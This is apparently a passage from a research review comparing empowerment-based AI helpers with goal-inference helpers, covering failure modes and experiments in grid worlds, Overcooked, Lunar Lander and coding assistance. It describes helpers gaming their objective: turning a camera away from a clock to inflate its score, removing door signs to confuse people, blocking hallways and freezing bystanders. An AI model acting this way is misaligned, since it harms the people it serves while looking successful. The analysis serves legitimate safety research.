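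The usual formula also assumes that people choose a whole sequence of actions in advance and never react to what happens along the way. Suppose a shuttle arrives at one of two platforms at random. Someone who looks first can always catch it if they want to, so they have one bit of control over whether they end up on board. Someone who must pick a platform beforehand catches it half the time, and the formula gives them only 0.32 bits. Salge and Polani point out that this assumption makes it impossible to account properly for people reacting to each other. A helper that relies on the formula will undervalue anything a person can do only by reacting to what they see, including most of what people do together.

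A wrong model of a person can also change where a helper goes. Salge and Polani describe a dungeon game by Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues in which a computer-controlled companion protected its own empowerment. The companion assumed that the player was equally likely to take any action, including shooting it, so it never stood in the player's line of fire and tended to keep its distance. The developers reduced the problem by having the companion assume that the player would never kill it, which works with a friendly player but would be a bad assumption with a hostile one.

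Assumptions about bystanders matter too. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant could freeze a bystander who shared a grid with its user. The assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander would move at random. According to the paper, it had no incentive to freeze the bystander because this calculation already allowed for the bystander's movements. It would have had an incentive if it had expected the bystander to walk up to a doorway and stay there.

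### A person who always does the same thing

Effective empowerment avoids the mistake with the stairs, because it counts only what the person tends to do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents this as an advantage, since the helper then supports the states a person is trying to reach and not every state there is. But an action can't carry more information than there was uncertainty about the action:

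$$I(A;\,S^+ \mid s) \;\le\; H(A \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is the person's action, $S^+$ is a later state, and $H$ is the *entropy* of the action, which measures in bits how uncertain the action is before the person takes it. If someone always takes the same action, the entropy is zero, and so is their effective empowerment, whatever the helper does. The helper scores zero whether it unlocks every door, locks them all or lets the building burn down. It has no reason to harm the person or to avoid harming them, so even a minor secondary aim, such as saving battery power, would decide what it does.

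Someone who is less predictable can still fare badly. Suppose a person with diabetes always goes to the kitchen for insulin in the evening. When their radio works, they are equally likely to pick any of four stations. The helper has enough power for only one of the kitchen door and the radio. The trip to the kitchen is certain, so it adds nothing to the score, while the radio adds 2 bits, so the helper powers the radio. People pursue what they badly need more predictably than what they could do without, so this measure gives the least weight to some of their most important needs.

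The helper could even gain by confusing people. For a Boltzmann-rational person in the hall with four open doors, effective empowerment depends on how reliably they choose:

| Reliability of the person's choices ($\beta$) | Chance of going to the room they want | Effective empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 2 bits |
| 2 | 71% | 1.33 bits |
| 5 | 98% | 0.17 bits |

Suppose this person wants the same room every day. If the helper takes the signs off the doors, the person has to guess. The helper's score then rises from 0.17 bits to 2, while the person's chance of success drops from 98% to 25%. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a related measure, *immediate choice*, which is the entropy of the next action and would also reward removing the signs. They assume that the agent they assist is Boltzmann-rational, so it never becomes completely predictable, but the table shows that it can be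 almost completely predictable.

One reply is that the helper adds up effective empowerment over the future, not just the present. Someone asleep takes no varied actions now, but they will tomorrow if the building hasn't burned down, so the helper has a reason to prevent a fire. The same goes for the person who needs insulin, provided the helper can foresee what happens without it. This protection depends on how much the helper discounts the future. If each step is a minute and counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the person's actions after eight hours of sleep have less than 1% of the weight of actions now. With a factor of 0.999, they have 62%. Neither factor protects someone whose actions never vary.

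Another reply is to return to the original definition of empowerment, which measures what the person could do. Du and colleagues tested something close to this in the Lunar Lander game with a simulated pilot who never touched the controls. Their copilot estimated how much control was available by trying random actions, so the pilot's inactivity didn't reduce the empowerment score to zero. The pilot never landed without help. It landed in 5.9% of games with a copilot trained only to land, and in 9.7% with one also rewarded for empowerment. The gain is small, but the empowerment term evidently still worked with a passive pilot.

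So if designers score what a person could do, the helper may provide stairs to someone who can't climb them, but if they instead score what the person tends to do, it may neglect the one thing the person always does.

### Ten switches or four rooms

The lighting panel in the workshop was worth more than the open doors because it had sixteen settings. Adding settings can widen this gap without limit. Ten independent switches on a wall have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings, so they give the person 10 bits, while four open rooms give 2 bits. If the helper has enough power for only the switches or the doors, it powers the switches and leaves the person locked in. A short horizon doesn't prevent this. If the person can flip one switch per step and the helper looks three steps ahead, the person can reach 176 settings, which is still about 7.5 bits.

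The helper favors switches just as strongly when it adds things one at a time. Each switch adds one bit, however many the person already has. A second room also adds one bit, but a third adds 0.58 and a fourth 0.42. After the second room, the helper will therefore always prefer another switch to another room, and seven switches add more empowerment than a hundred rooms. Enough switches can outweigh any number of rooms, so the possible loss has no limit as long as somebody can supply more switches.

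The opposite mistake is to leave something out. Suppose the helper's state description records which room the person is in but nothing about their health. A boiler room with a slow carbon monoxide leak is locked, and opening it would give the person a fifth room. The helper opens it because that raises its measure of the person's empowerment by 0.32 bits. The headaches the person gets there don't lower that measure, and neither would any worse harm that left them able to walk from room to room. The helper would badly damage the person's health if doing so raised the measure even slightly.

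Maximizing empowerment does offer some protection here, because a person who is dead or unconscious can't do anything and so has zero empowerment. Salge and Polani note that an agent protecting empowerment therefore avoids death without anyone adding a penalty for it. This would protect the person from a fatal leak even if the state description never mentions health, provided the helper can predict that people who enter the boiler room stop moving. But it only guards against extreme harm. Pain, grief and loss of privacy may leave a person just as able to move around as before, and asbestos exposure might do so for decades.

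Designers can try to choose the variables better. Salge and Polani observe that an agent that senses only positions will care only about mobility, while one with vision may also care about which views are available. They say that the choice of human senses in the model strongly affects which human capacities the robot protects, and they suggest limiting the robot's own sensors to those linked to abilities worth preserving. Designers must then judge which abilities those are, which requires a rough guess about what people want. They therefore do part of the goal inference that the helper is meant to avoid.

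Salge and Polani also discuss computing empowerment separately for different groups of variables and then combining the results. They expect a bit of the human's control over their own situation to be worth more than a bit of control over the robot. In the hall, designers could count each bit of access to rooms ten times as much as a bit of control over switches. The four rooms would then be worth 20, and a panel would need 21 switches to beat them. Giving rooms absolute priority would stop any panel from beating them, but Salge and Polani point out that some small difference in the top-ranked score almost always exists, so lower-ranked scores would almost never affect what the helper does. A cap might work better. If all the switches together could count for at most one bit, no panel would be worth more than access to a second room. The designers would still have to know which things to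 cap.

### Covering the clock

Myers and colleagues warn about helpers that restrict their own observations, and they link this warning to their method's assumption that the human and the helper share one state description.

Hiding part of the outcome only makes the person's influence harder to see, so it can't raise the true score, but hiding part of the present situation can raise it. Suppose a person always goes to the study in the morning and to the kitchen in the evening. A helper that can see the clock in the hall knows where they will go, so it learns nothing new from their action, and their effective empowerment is zero. If the helper turns its camera away from the clock, it can no longer tell morning from evening. The person now seems equally likely to go to either room, so the helper learns one bit from each trip, and the score rises from zero to one bit even though only the helper's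 knowledge has changed.

This trick doesn't directly harm the person, but avoiding clocks takes time that the helper could spend opening doors. The helper may also overlook a fire if not seeing it makes the person's movements look more like free choices. The obvious remedy is to compute the score from a record the helper can't alter, such as footage from a separate camera. That is easy in a simulation, where the designers have access to the full state, but harder in a home where the helper carries the only sensors.

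### Rooms beyond the horizon

Suppose a bedroom is five steps down a corridor from the person, and the helper looks three steps ahead. The person can't reach the bedroom within three steps, so the helper's estimate of the person's empowerment is the same whether or not a trolley blocks the corridor at the fourth step. If that spot is convenient for parking the trolley, the helper will park it there.

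A simulation by Salge and Polani shows the same effect in a helpful robot. A laser barrier blocks a person's way, and the robot can shield them from it with its own body. Blocking the laser raises the person's empowerment only when the person is close enough to walk past. When the robot is far from the person, every position it could take scores the same, so it has no reason to move toward where it will be needed. Salge and Polani call the time horizon a "critical limitation" and consider the approach best suited to situations with immediate consequences.

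Helpers usually add up their scores over future steps, which makes the cutoff less sharp. Once the person is two steps down the corridor, the bedroom is only three steps away and starts to count. A helper that expects the person to walk that way will take the bedroom into account if it gives enough weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.7, a score two steps ahead counts about half as much as a present one, but with 0.1 it counts only 1% as much.

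Franzmeyer and colleagues tested both settings on small grids in which a simulated agent tried to reach an apple. In one grid, a door blocked the agent's way and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. With a long horizon and a high discount factor, the helper went to the switch and stayed there. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, it did nothing useful, and the agent never got the apple.

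In the other grid, the apple was at the end of a dead-end hallway, and the agent could reach it without help. A helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the mouth of the hallway, which kept the agent where it had more moves to choose from. On these grids an agent can step in four directions or stay still, so one step from an open cell can lead to five positions, or 2.32 bits, while one step from the end of a narrow hallway can lead to only two, or one bit. The agent always failed to reach the apple, though it would always have succeeded without the helper.

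A longer horizon cured both problems for their own method. When the helper looks far enough to take in the whole grid, blocking the hallway removes the hallway's cells from the agent's reach, so the helper has a reason to stay out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend a large horizon and a high discount factor, and suggest constrained optimization as another possible remedy. (That would mean keeping the other agent's options above a minimum instead of always pushing for more.)

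But a long horizon didn't help the method of Du and colleagues, which they tested on the same grids with every horizon from 1 to 12:

| Horizon, in steps | Opens the door | Keeps out of the hallway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 to 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 to 12 | No | No |

Only a horizon of 2 worked for both the door and the hallway. The original software looks 10 steps ahead and failed in both, and on a grid this small, a horizon of 12 steps is effectively unlimited. The horizon may not be the only cause of the failures, because Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the measure also counted some of the helper's own options. They were also comparing a rival method with their own. Still, a designer who had tested this helper only on the door, with a horizon of 3, would have seen it succeed and had no warning that it would fail in the hallway.

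### Looking too far ahead

But a longer horizon can make the helper ignore delays. Suppose a locked door in the hall has a key, but fetching it takes the person 40 steps. A helper with a horizon of 100 steps gives the locked hall and the open hall the same score, since the person can reach all four rooms either way. It therefore has no reason to unlock the door or to avoid locking another one. If people can undo everything given enough time, every state gets the same score at a sufficiently long horizon, and the objective gives the helper no reason to choose one action over another.

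Effective empowerment gives no guidance at that range either, since it falls to nearly zero everywhere once the person's wants are known.

This failure is milder than the others because the helper still accounts for anything the person can't undo. It ignores only delays shorter than the horizon, since a room that takes longer to reach no longer counts as reachable. With a horizon of 100 steps, for example, it could ignore a delay of 99 steps. That may be too long for someone who needs insulin now, but a helper whose model includes the need for insulin would treat the person's death as an irreversible loss.

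Myers and colleagues avoid a fixed horizon by looking a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. If each further step is 0.9 times as likely as the one before, the chance of looking at least five steps ahead is 66%, and the chance of looking at least 40 is 1.6%. The bedroom down the corridor then matters a good deal, and a 40-step detour is a serious loss. This sensible compromise removes the sharp cutoff, but the designers still have to choose the factor. With 0.5 instead of 0.9, the chance of looking at least five steps ahead is only 6%.

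A longer horizon also changes which harms the helper accepts. Salge and Polani compare the problem to environmental law, which restricts what people may do now to prevent damage later. They conjecture that a robot looking far enough ahead would protect itself and stay responsive to people, because it would foresee that people need it. In their example, a robot can save all the robots in the world by giving one person a scratch, and a far-sighted robot might do it to prevent worse injuries later. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but it depends on a long-range forecast. If each step of a 100-step forecast is right 99% of the time, the whole forecast is right only about 37% of the time. A helper that accepts definite harm now in return for options later needs a much better model than one that only opens doors.

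### When nothing is wrong with the model

Every failure so far has come from something the designers got wrong or left out. In Myers and colleagues' example of a family deciding to have a child, the helper can fail even without such a mistake or omission.

Suppose the family can choose among eight vacation destinations without a child and two with one. Before they decide whether to have a child, all ten combinations are open, which gives them $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits of empowerment. If the helper prevents them from having a child, only eight remain, which gives 3 bits. A helper that considers only their present empowerment should therefore leave the choice open.

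Now suppose the helper adds up empowerment over ten years and correctly predicts that the family will have a child after the first. If it leaves them alone, they have 3.32 bits in the first year and one bit in each of the other nine, or about 12.3 in total. If it prevents the child, they have 3 bits every year, or 30 in total, so it prevents the child. The helper has the right model of the family, the right list of destinations and a horizon long enough to include the consequences, but the family still loses the life they wanted because the helper maximizes their empowerment rather than what they want.

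Salge and Polani describe the same pattern with a cliff. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment tends to stand where it could jump off, but it doesn't jump, because it would then have to climb back up or would be broken. Keeping an option without using it is fine for an agent choosing for itself, but a helper that applied the same rule to people would favor states where they have choices but never make any that narrow the rest. Du and colleagues' copilot behaved a little like this, hovering instead of landing, when its designers gave empowerment too much weight.

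A better state description doesn't solve the problem. The designers could also count possibilities that a child adds to the family's life, such as eight different ways the child might grow up. With two vacation destinations, that makes 16 outcomes, or 4 bits a year, which is more than the 3 bits without a child. The helper would no longer obstruct this family, but it would have a reason to push another couple into having a child they don't want. No single list of outcomes gives the right answer for both, because that depends on what each of them wants.

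A couple trying for a child has given fairly clear evidence of what they want, so a defense of the helper shouldn't treat their preferences as random. Such a defense could draw on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Franzmeyer and colleagues cite. It shows that, under certain symmetry conditions, an action leading to a larger set of futures is the best one for most possible reward functions. If the family's preferences among the ten outcomes were completely random, their favorite would be a childless one 80% of the time. But Franzmeyer and colleagues say only that keeping options open gives the best chance when nothing more is known, and that it offers no guarantee in the worst case.

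Requiring a minimum of empowerment is safer here than maximizing it. If the helper only had to ensure that the family kept at least one bit of choice, it would accept the child, since two destinations provide one bit. But if the family could afford only one destination with a child, they would have zero bits, and the helper would obstruct them again. The designers also have to specify what the helper should do once the minimum is met. Salge and Polani treat empowerment as secondary to a robot's main task, for example as a way to choose between actions that achieve the task equally well. Such a helper would do much less harm in the family's case, but something else has to supply the main task, which again raises the question of what the person wants.

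### Small errors and wrong assumptions

The third premise, that a helper with a wrong empowerment estimate still leaves the person many options, roughly holds for small estimation errors, which typically take away one room out of several, but it fails for misspecification. The helper with the stairway took away every room because of one false belief, and the helper with the switches would trade away any number of rooms. Neither helper's own estimates would show that anything was wrong. At their worst, wrong assumptions in an empowerment helper harm the person as much as a wrong goal does in a helper that infers rewards.

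How often these failures would happen is unclear. The horizon failures occurred in Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, but a limited literature search found no experiment in which a helper neglected a predictable person or chose useless switches over rooms. Those two cases follow from the definitions, and designers of a real system might anticipate and prevent them.

Designers can check some of these assumptions in advance. They can find out whether a person climbs stairs, and they can run a helper at several horizons to see whether it gets in the person's way. They can't check the state description in the same way, because what the person can reach doesn't determine whether switches matter more than rooms, or vacations more than children.

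## Experiments that compare the two kinds of helper

A limited search found no experiment that tests whether empowerment helpers fail more mildly by putting errors of several sizes into both kinds of helper and recording how much each person lost. It also found no direct comparison of the two newer than the 2026 revision of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The existing comparisons mostly measure how often people succeed, so most of the evidence about how severe the failures are is in the details of those experiments.

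### A goal missing from the list

Du and colleagues built a grid in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person, who heads straight for a goal whenever the way is clear. The helper can move a block to any adjacent free square. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. The person starts either in a corner behind two blocks or in the center with a block on each side. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials of each case with random goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

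They gave the goal-inference helper one of three lists of candidate goals, and compared it with an exact empowerment helper, one that used the quick variance approximation, and one that knew the goal:

| Helper | Person in the corner: success, average steps | Person in the center: success, average steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
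| Goal inference, two candidates without the right one | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Empowerment, quick approximation | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |

Goal inference worked best when the list was short and correct. Success in the center fell to 55% when the list left out the right goal, and to 50% when it contained every square, including the right one. So a helper that was too unsure which squares to keep clear got the lowest score in the table, below one that was confident and wrong.

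The failures in both cases were familiar. A block was on the goal, and the person waited next to it until time ran out.

An empowerment helper may also put a block on the goal, but the block limits where the person can go, so the helper has a reason to move it again even if the person does nothing. This is the experiment's best evidence for milder failure, because the mistake is temporary even if nobody notices it.

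The step counts are harder to interpret because they leave out the failed trials. In the center, the helper that treated every square as a candidate seems faster than the one that always succeeded, probably because the trials it failed would have taken longer. Whether the empowerment helper's slowness outweighs the other helper's failures depends on how bad a failure is. In the center, the empowerment helper takes 2.2 more steps than goal inference with the right list. If each failure counts as 1,000 steps, goal inference is faster on average only if it fails in fewer than about one trial in 450. If the person could get someone to clear the block after 20 steps in total, goal inference could fail in one trial in eight and still be as fast. Du and colleagues didn't vary how bad a failure was, so their results support empowerment strongly if a block on the goal is a disaster, but only weakly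 if it is a nuisance.

The test also favored the empowerment helper. Its main assumption, that the person can enter any free neighboring square, was always true, while the goal-inference helper sometimes had a wrong list of goals. The empowerment helper's only error came from the quick approximation, which led to one failure in the 100 corner trials, so the true failure rate could be anything up to about 5%. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues also pointed out that in both of the paper's test environments, having more reachable states directly raises the chance of reaching the goal. The grid contains nothing like a panel of useless switches that could divert an empowerment helper from what the person needs.

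### When random help is better

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used a harder version of the same grid, with up to ten blocks instead of two. It compared its own method of learning empowerment with the older approximation by Du and colleagues, goal inference, reward inference, and a helper that acted at random. With two blocks, the two empowerment methods eventually performed about equally well, although the new one learned more slowly. With more blocks, the older approximation did worse than acting at random. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on all but the easiest version.

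Myers and colleagues then moved to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A simulated cook, trained to imitate human players, fetches ingredients and cooks them, while the helper moves ingredients and dishes around the same kitchen. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Reward inference | Older empowerment approximation | Random actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
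| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In Cramped Room, the older approximation scored 93% below random actions, which is much worse than Myers and colleagues suggest when they write that it "performs no better than random." Reward inference scored 43% below random there. In Asymmetric Advantages, the older approximation scored 38% below random actions, while reward inference did no worse than random. In the Coordination Ring, both scored close to random.

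This is direct evidence against a general claim that empowerment helpers fail mildly. The score measures how much the cook and the helper achieved, so it is a better measure of severity than a success rate. Most or all of the runs in Cramped Room must have gone badly, rather than one disaster lowering the average of many normal runs. If a single run out of the 15 had produced all the points, the uncertainty in the average would have been about four times the reported 1.31.

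The older approximation may not measure empowerment properly, and the new method beat random actions in all three kitchens, by 21% to 40%. This is a fair defense of empowerment as an objective, but the claim about milder failure concerns helpers whose estimates are wrong, and here a wrong estimate lost almost all the points. The designers could tell the estimate was bad only because they knew the goal was to serve food and could count the points, which isn't possible when the person's goal is unknown.

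Myers and colleagues don't explain the collapse in Cramped Room. One plausible cause is that the older method estimates the cook's options by simulating random actions. A cook acting at random rarely picks up an ingredient, carries it to the stove and puts it in the pot, so the estimate would mostly reflect how far the cook can wander. A helper that gives the cook more room to wander might help little with the cooking, or even hinder it.

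The results also don't show whether the helper left the cook worse off than working alone, because they include no score for a cook without a helper. In a narrow kitchen, even a helper that acts at random may pass along something useful or get in the way. And the reward-inference helper was basic. It recovered a reward function from a learned estimate of how good each action is, and took none of the precautions that more careful reward learners take.

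Because the new method does not guess the cook's goal, its helper can support choices that look inefficient. In one recorded episode in the Coordination Ring, the helper waited until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion to the same pot, although a second pot nearby was almost full. Finishing the fuller pot would probably have produced a dish sooner, but if the cook had a reason to prefer the empty pot, the helper acted in line with it.

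In the grid, Myers and colleagues found that the method did far worse when it considered only the empowerment available at the current step than when it gave weight to later steps. They acknowledge that they tested only simulated people, who may behave differently from real ones.

### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du and colleagues tested real people in a version of Lunar Lander where two flags mark the landing site. A copilot program receives the player's commands and can change them. The program isn't given the flags' location, but it stores the player's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues trained two versions, one rewarded only for landing successfully and one that also received a bonus for the player's empowerment, estimated from ten random flights starting from each state.

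They first tried the copilots with simulated pilots, each with a known weakness:

| Simulated pilot | Lands alone | With the landing-only copilot | With the empowerment bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never acts | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats the previous command 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

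The pilot who often gave wrong commands landed slightly less often with the landing-only copilot than alone. The copilot with the empowerment bonus more than doubled this pilot's success. No pilot did worse with it than alone, which fits the claim that empowerment makes a helper less likely to leave people worse off.

In the main study, 20 people practiced for 25 games and then played 50 games with each copilot. Half used one copilot first and half the other, and nobody knew how the two differed. Participants landed in 33% of games with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 4.7 for leaving them enough control and the other 3.6, but this difference was no longer significant after Du and colleagues corrected for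 the number of questions. Some players said the copilot kept the craft stable but reduced their control over the side thrusters.

Both copilots in this study got a reward for landing where the player wanted to land, and both could learn to guess the place from the player's commands. Du and colleagues say that this training implicitly attempts to infer the goal. The study therefore doesn't compare empowerment with reward inference. It shows that adding a little empowerment to goal inference helped, which supports combining the two more than using either one alone.

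The weight on the bonus also mattered. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 in simulation and chose 0.001. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A reviewer of the paper noted that a craft near the landing site has fewer places to end up. The bonus can therefore reward the copilot for preventing the landing that the player wants, which may partly explain this behavior.

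Lunar Lander is well suited to measuring how severe failures are, because players can fail by crashing, flying off the screen or running out of time. In a real craft, running out of time while hovering could be far less serious than a crash. The published results count all three as failures, so they don't show whether the bonus replaced crashes with safe hovering. In the sample flights that Du and colleagues show, the copilot with the bonus moves more slowly and steadily, while the copilot without it swings the craft left as the player steers right. These flights suggest that the bonus makes failures gentler, but a few chosen examples can't establish it. Participants still failed in two thirds of their games with the better copilot, and the study doesn't report how often they landed without a copilot.

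Du and colleagues trained each copilot for 500 games with the simulated pilot who repeats commands before letting it learn from the participants. The best copilots of each kind did about equally well with that simulated pilot, but the one with the bonus did much better with real people. One possible reason is that the bonus helps most when the pilot differs from the one in training. If so, the study would be evidence that empowerment works well even when the helper's model of the person is wrong, but Du and colleagues didn't design it to test this.

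### Text that a programmer has to delete

Ellis and colleagues studied mistakes that people can undo with the delete key. To train their coding assistant, they cut each program at a random point and had a language model calculate how predictable the rest was. If $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ is the text before the cut, they kept the longest continuation for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1}, \dots, \ell_{n+i} \mid \ell_1, \dots, \ell_n) < \eta$$

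Here $\hat\pi$ is the probability that the language model gives the next $i$ tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and $\eta$ is a threshold in bits. They then trained the assistant to write just that continuation.

The threshold determines how much the assistant writes. In tests with simulated programmers, Ellis and colleagues set it at 0.32, which requires a continuation to have a probability of at least 80%. If every token is 99% predictable, the assistant learns to write 22 tokens and stop. In the study with real programmers, they set it at 4, which allows any continuation with a probability above about 6%. The assistant could then write 275 tokens of the same predictable text. It could also write past three points where the programmer was equally likely to go either way, because its chance of guessing all three correctly, one in eight, is still above 6%.

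A threshold that is too low does little harm, because the assistant stops early and the programmer types more. If the threshold is too high, the assistant starts making the programmer's decisions, which the method is supposed to prevent. The programmer then has to delete the wrong text, or may keep a bug if the text looks right. Ellis and colleagues chose a threshold of 4 because participants in a pilot study liked it. They don't report results for a range of thresholds, so we don't know how quickly the harm grows as the setting gets worse.

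In the main study, 18 programmers worked on a problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither the programmers nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the empowerment-trained assistant in practice. Eleven thought its suggestions were more relevant, which could easily be chance. The other assistant was the same language model without the empowerment training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. It didn't learn the programmer's reward function, so the study doesn't compare empowerment with reward inference.

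In these experiments with real people, the number of deleted characters is the closest measure of severity. Programmers deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion from the empowerment-trained assistant and 12.91 per accepted suggestion from the rival. But the rival's suggestions were nearly twice as long, at 82 characters against 44. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text from the empowerment-trained assistant and 16% of the text from the rival. The mistakes were therefore smaller because the suggestions were shorter, and not clearly because the text was better. Having less text to undo is still a kind of mildness, but a designer could get some of it by simply limiting the length of suggestions.

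The tests with simulated programmers did include rivals with shorter suggestions, and the training made a clearer difference there. With one language model playing the programmer, the programmer solved 17 to 18% of 554 competition problems with an empowerment-trained assistant and at most 10% with any rival. With a different model as the programmer, the figures were 22 to 28% and at most 20%. These are again success rates, which don't measure how severe the failures were. The tests also didn't report how a programmer did alone, so some of the rivals may have reduced the programmer's success.

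This assistant may not be goal-agnostic at all. It is instructed to "try to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be," and predicting someone's next line requires some idea of what they are trying to do. The assistant differs from a typical reward-inference helper mainly in where it stops, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from restraint that a goal-inferring helper could also show.

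Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, found that a helper that simply suggests the best action for the task can leave people worse off than no help. For example, a driver might accept a turn onto a faster road, then ignore the next instruction and get lost. Their remedy is for the helper to estimate which suggestions the person accepts and what the person does otherwise. They also tested this helper with wrong estimates of the person, which most of the other experiments don't do, but they didn't compare it with an empowerment helper.

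### Bystanders who lose influence

A care-home robot that clears a corridor for one resident may block another. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, note that a caregiver may want to support someone's general autonomy, not just help with a particular task, and call empowerment a promising way to do so. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines how empowering one person affects a bystander.

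The experiments take place on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The person and a bystander each walk toward their own goal, and when either arrives, their next goal appears elsewhere. Yang and colleagues trained one helper to maximize the person's empowerment and another to get the person to their goal. They then compared the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode with what it would be if the helper acted at random. A lower total with the trained helper meant that the bystander had lost influence.

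They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. These are the shares of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

| What the helper can do | Empowerment helper | Goal-inference helper | Is the difference significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% | No |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% | No |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% | Yes |
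| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% | Yes |

The less capable helpers harmed bystanders about equally often whichever objective they had. The more capable empowerment helper harmed them much less often. Yang and colleagues suggest that a helper that can move any box has more ways to help the person without getting in the bystander's way. They explain the 96% by supposing that the goal-inference helper treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The empowerment helper would have less to gain from this, since it expects random movement anyway. Yang and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis, for example by changing how the empowerment helper expects the bystander to move.

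The comparison with a random helper could also affect the bottom row. A random helper will sometimes freeze the bystander too, so a helper that rarely does so looks good by comparison. This may make the empowerment helper look slightly better than it is. It makes the result for goal inference more striking, because that helper left the bystander with less influence than the random helper did.

The table shows how often bystanders lost influence but not how much, which limits its apparent support for empowerment as the milder approach. The paper's definition counts any decrease as harm. If Yang and colleagues applied it literally, a helper with no real effect on the bystander would count as harmful in about half the layouts, because small random differences go either way. Rates of 43% or 49% would then be very weak evidence of harm.

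The rates may not reflect the effects of wrong inference either. According to the main text, the second helper infers the person's goal, but according to an appendix, it can see the goal. If the appendix is right, that helper had access to the person's actual goal and still reduced the bystander's influence in 96% of the layouts when it could freeze people. Better inference would not prevent this, because the person's goal does not include the bystander's interests.

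A theorem in the paper makes the same point more generally. Suppose the helper takes some actions that benefit the person at the bystander's expense, and takes them more often than a random helper would. Let $\eta$ be the number of extra actions of this kind, with later ones counting for less (this $\eta$ is unrelated to the coding threshold), and let $\delta$ be the least that each one costs the bystander in bits. The bystander loses influence overall if

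$$\eta\,\delta > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ is the most that the bystander can gain in other ways. With 20 extra actions that cost at least 0.1 bits each, the bystander loses out unless they gain 2 bits elsewhere. The theorem doesn't require the helper to have made any mistake. It is close to bookkeeping, however, and doesn't predict how often a helper will take such actions.

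Yang and colleagues also examined the layouts where bystanders lost the most. In one, where the helper could only push boxes, the empowerment helper failed more severely than the goal-inference helper. It pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. The goal-inference helper didn't do this, presumably because it was moving the person it assisted toward their own goal.

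In another layout, the helper could push and pull boxes. In some training runs, it arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood there until the person it was serving came that way. In a third layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and a helper that could move any box left it there. The bystander counts as having lost influence because a random helper would eventually have moved the box by accident, but they were no worse off than with no helper. The loss was greater with goal inference because the person being served never had a goal in that corner, whereas the empowerment helper had some reason to give that person access to it.

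The measure of influence covers only three steps. It records how much the bystander's next action affects their position after two more random moves. For a bystander on open floor who can step in four directions or stand still, this is about 0.7 bits. The measure doesn't account for which squares the bystander wants to reach, so it doesn't reflect that the helper was standing on the only one that mattered to them.

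One possible remedy is a helper that maximizes the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. The ordinary empowerment helper reduced the bystander's influence in 106 of them (96%), the same rate as the freezing helper in the table. So the lower rates for empowerment in the table depend on the kind of layout.

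In those 106 layouts, the helper that served both people increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached their goals more often, but the person the helper was meant to assist reached theirs less often. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and say there is no correct answer about whom to favor. The helper would also need a model of what each bystander can do, and any of those models could be wrong.

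## Whether milder failure is enough for advanced systems

The fifth premise is that milder failure is good enough for the systems people are building. The main argument for it is that a person who keeps real control over an AI system can notice and correct its errors, so its designers don't have to get everything right at the start.

### Correction instead of precision

Paul Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, made this argument for AI systems in general. He calls a system *corrigible* if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it does and keep effective control of their resources. A system that simply pursued a slightly wrong idea of what the person in charge wants would build the same error into any successor it designed. But even a rough picture of the person is enough to predict that they would want the error removed,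 so a corrigible system helps to remove it. Many slightly wrong starting points therefore lead to the same acceptable result, and Christiano calls this set of starting points a "broad basin of attraction."

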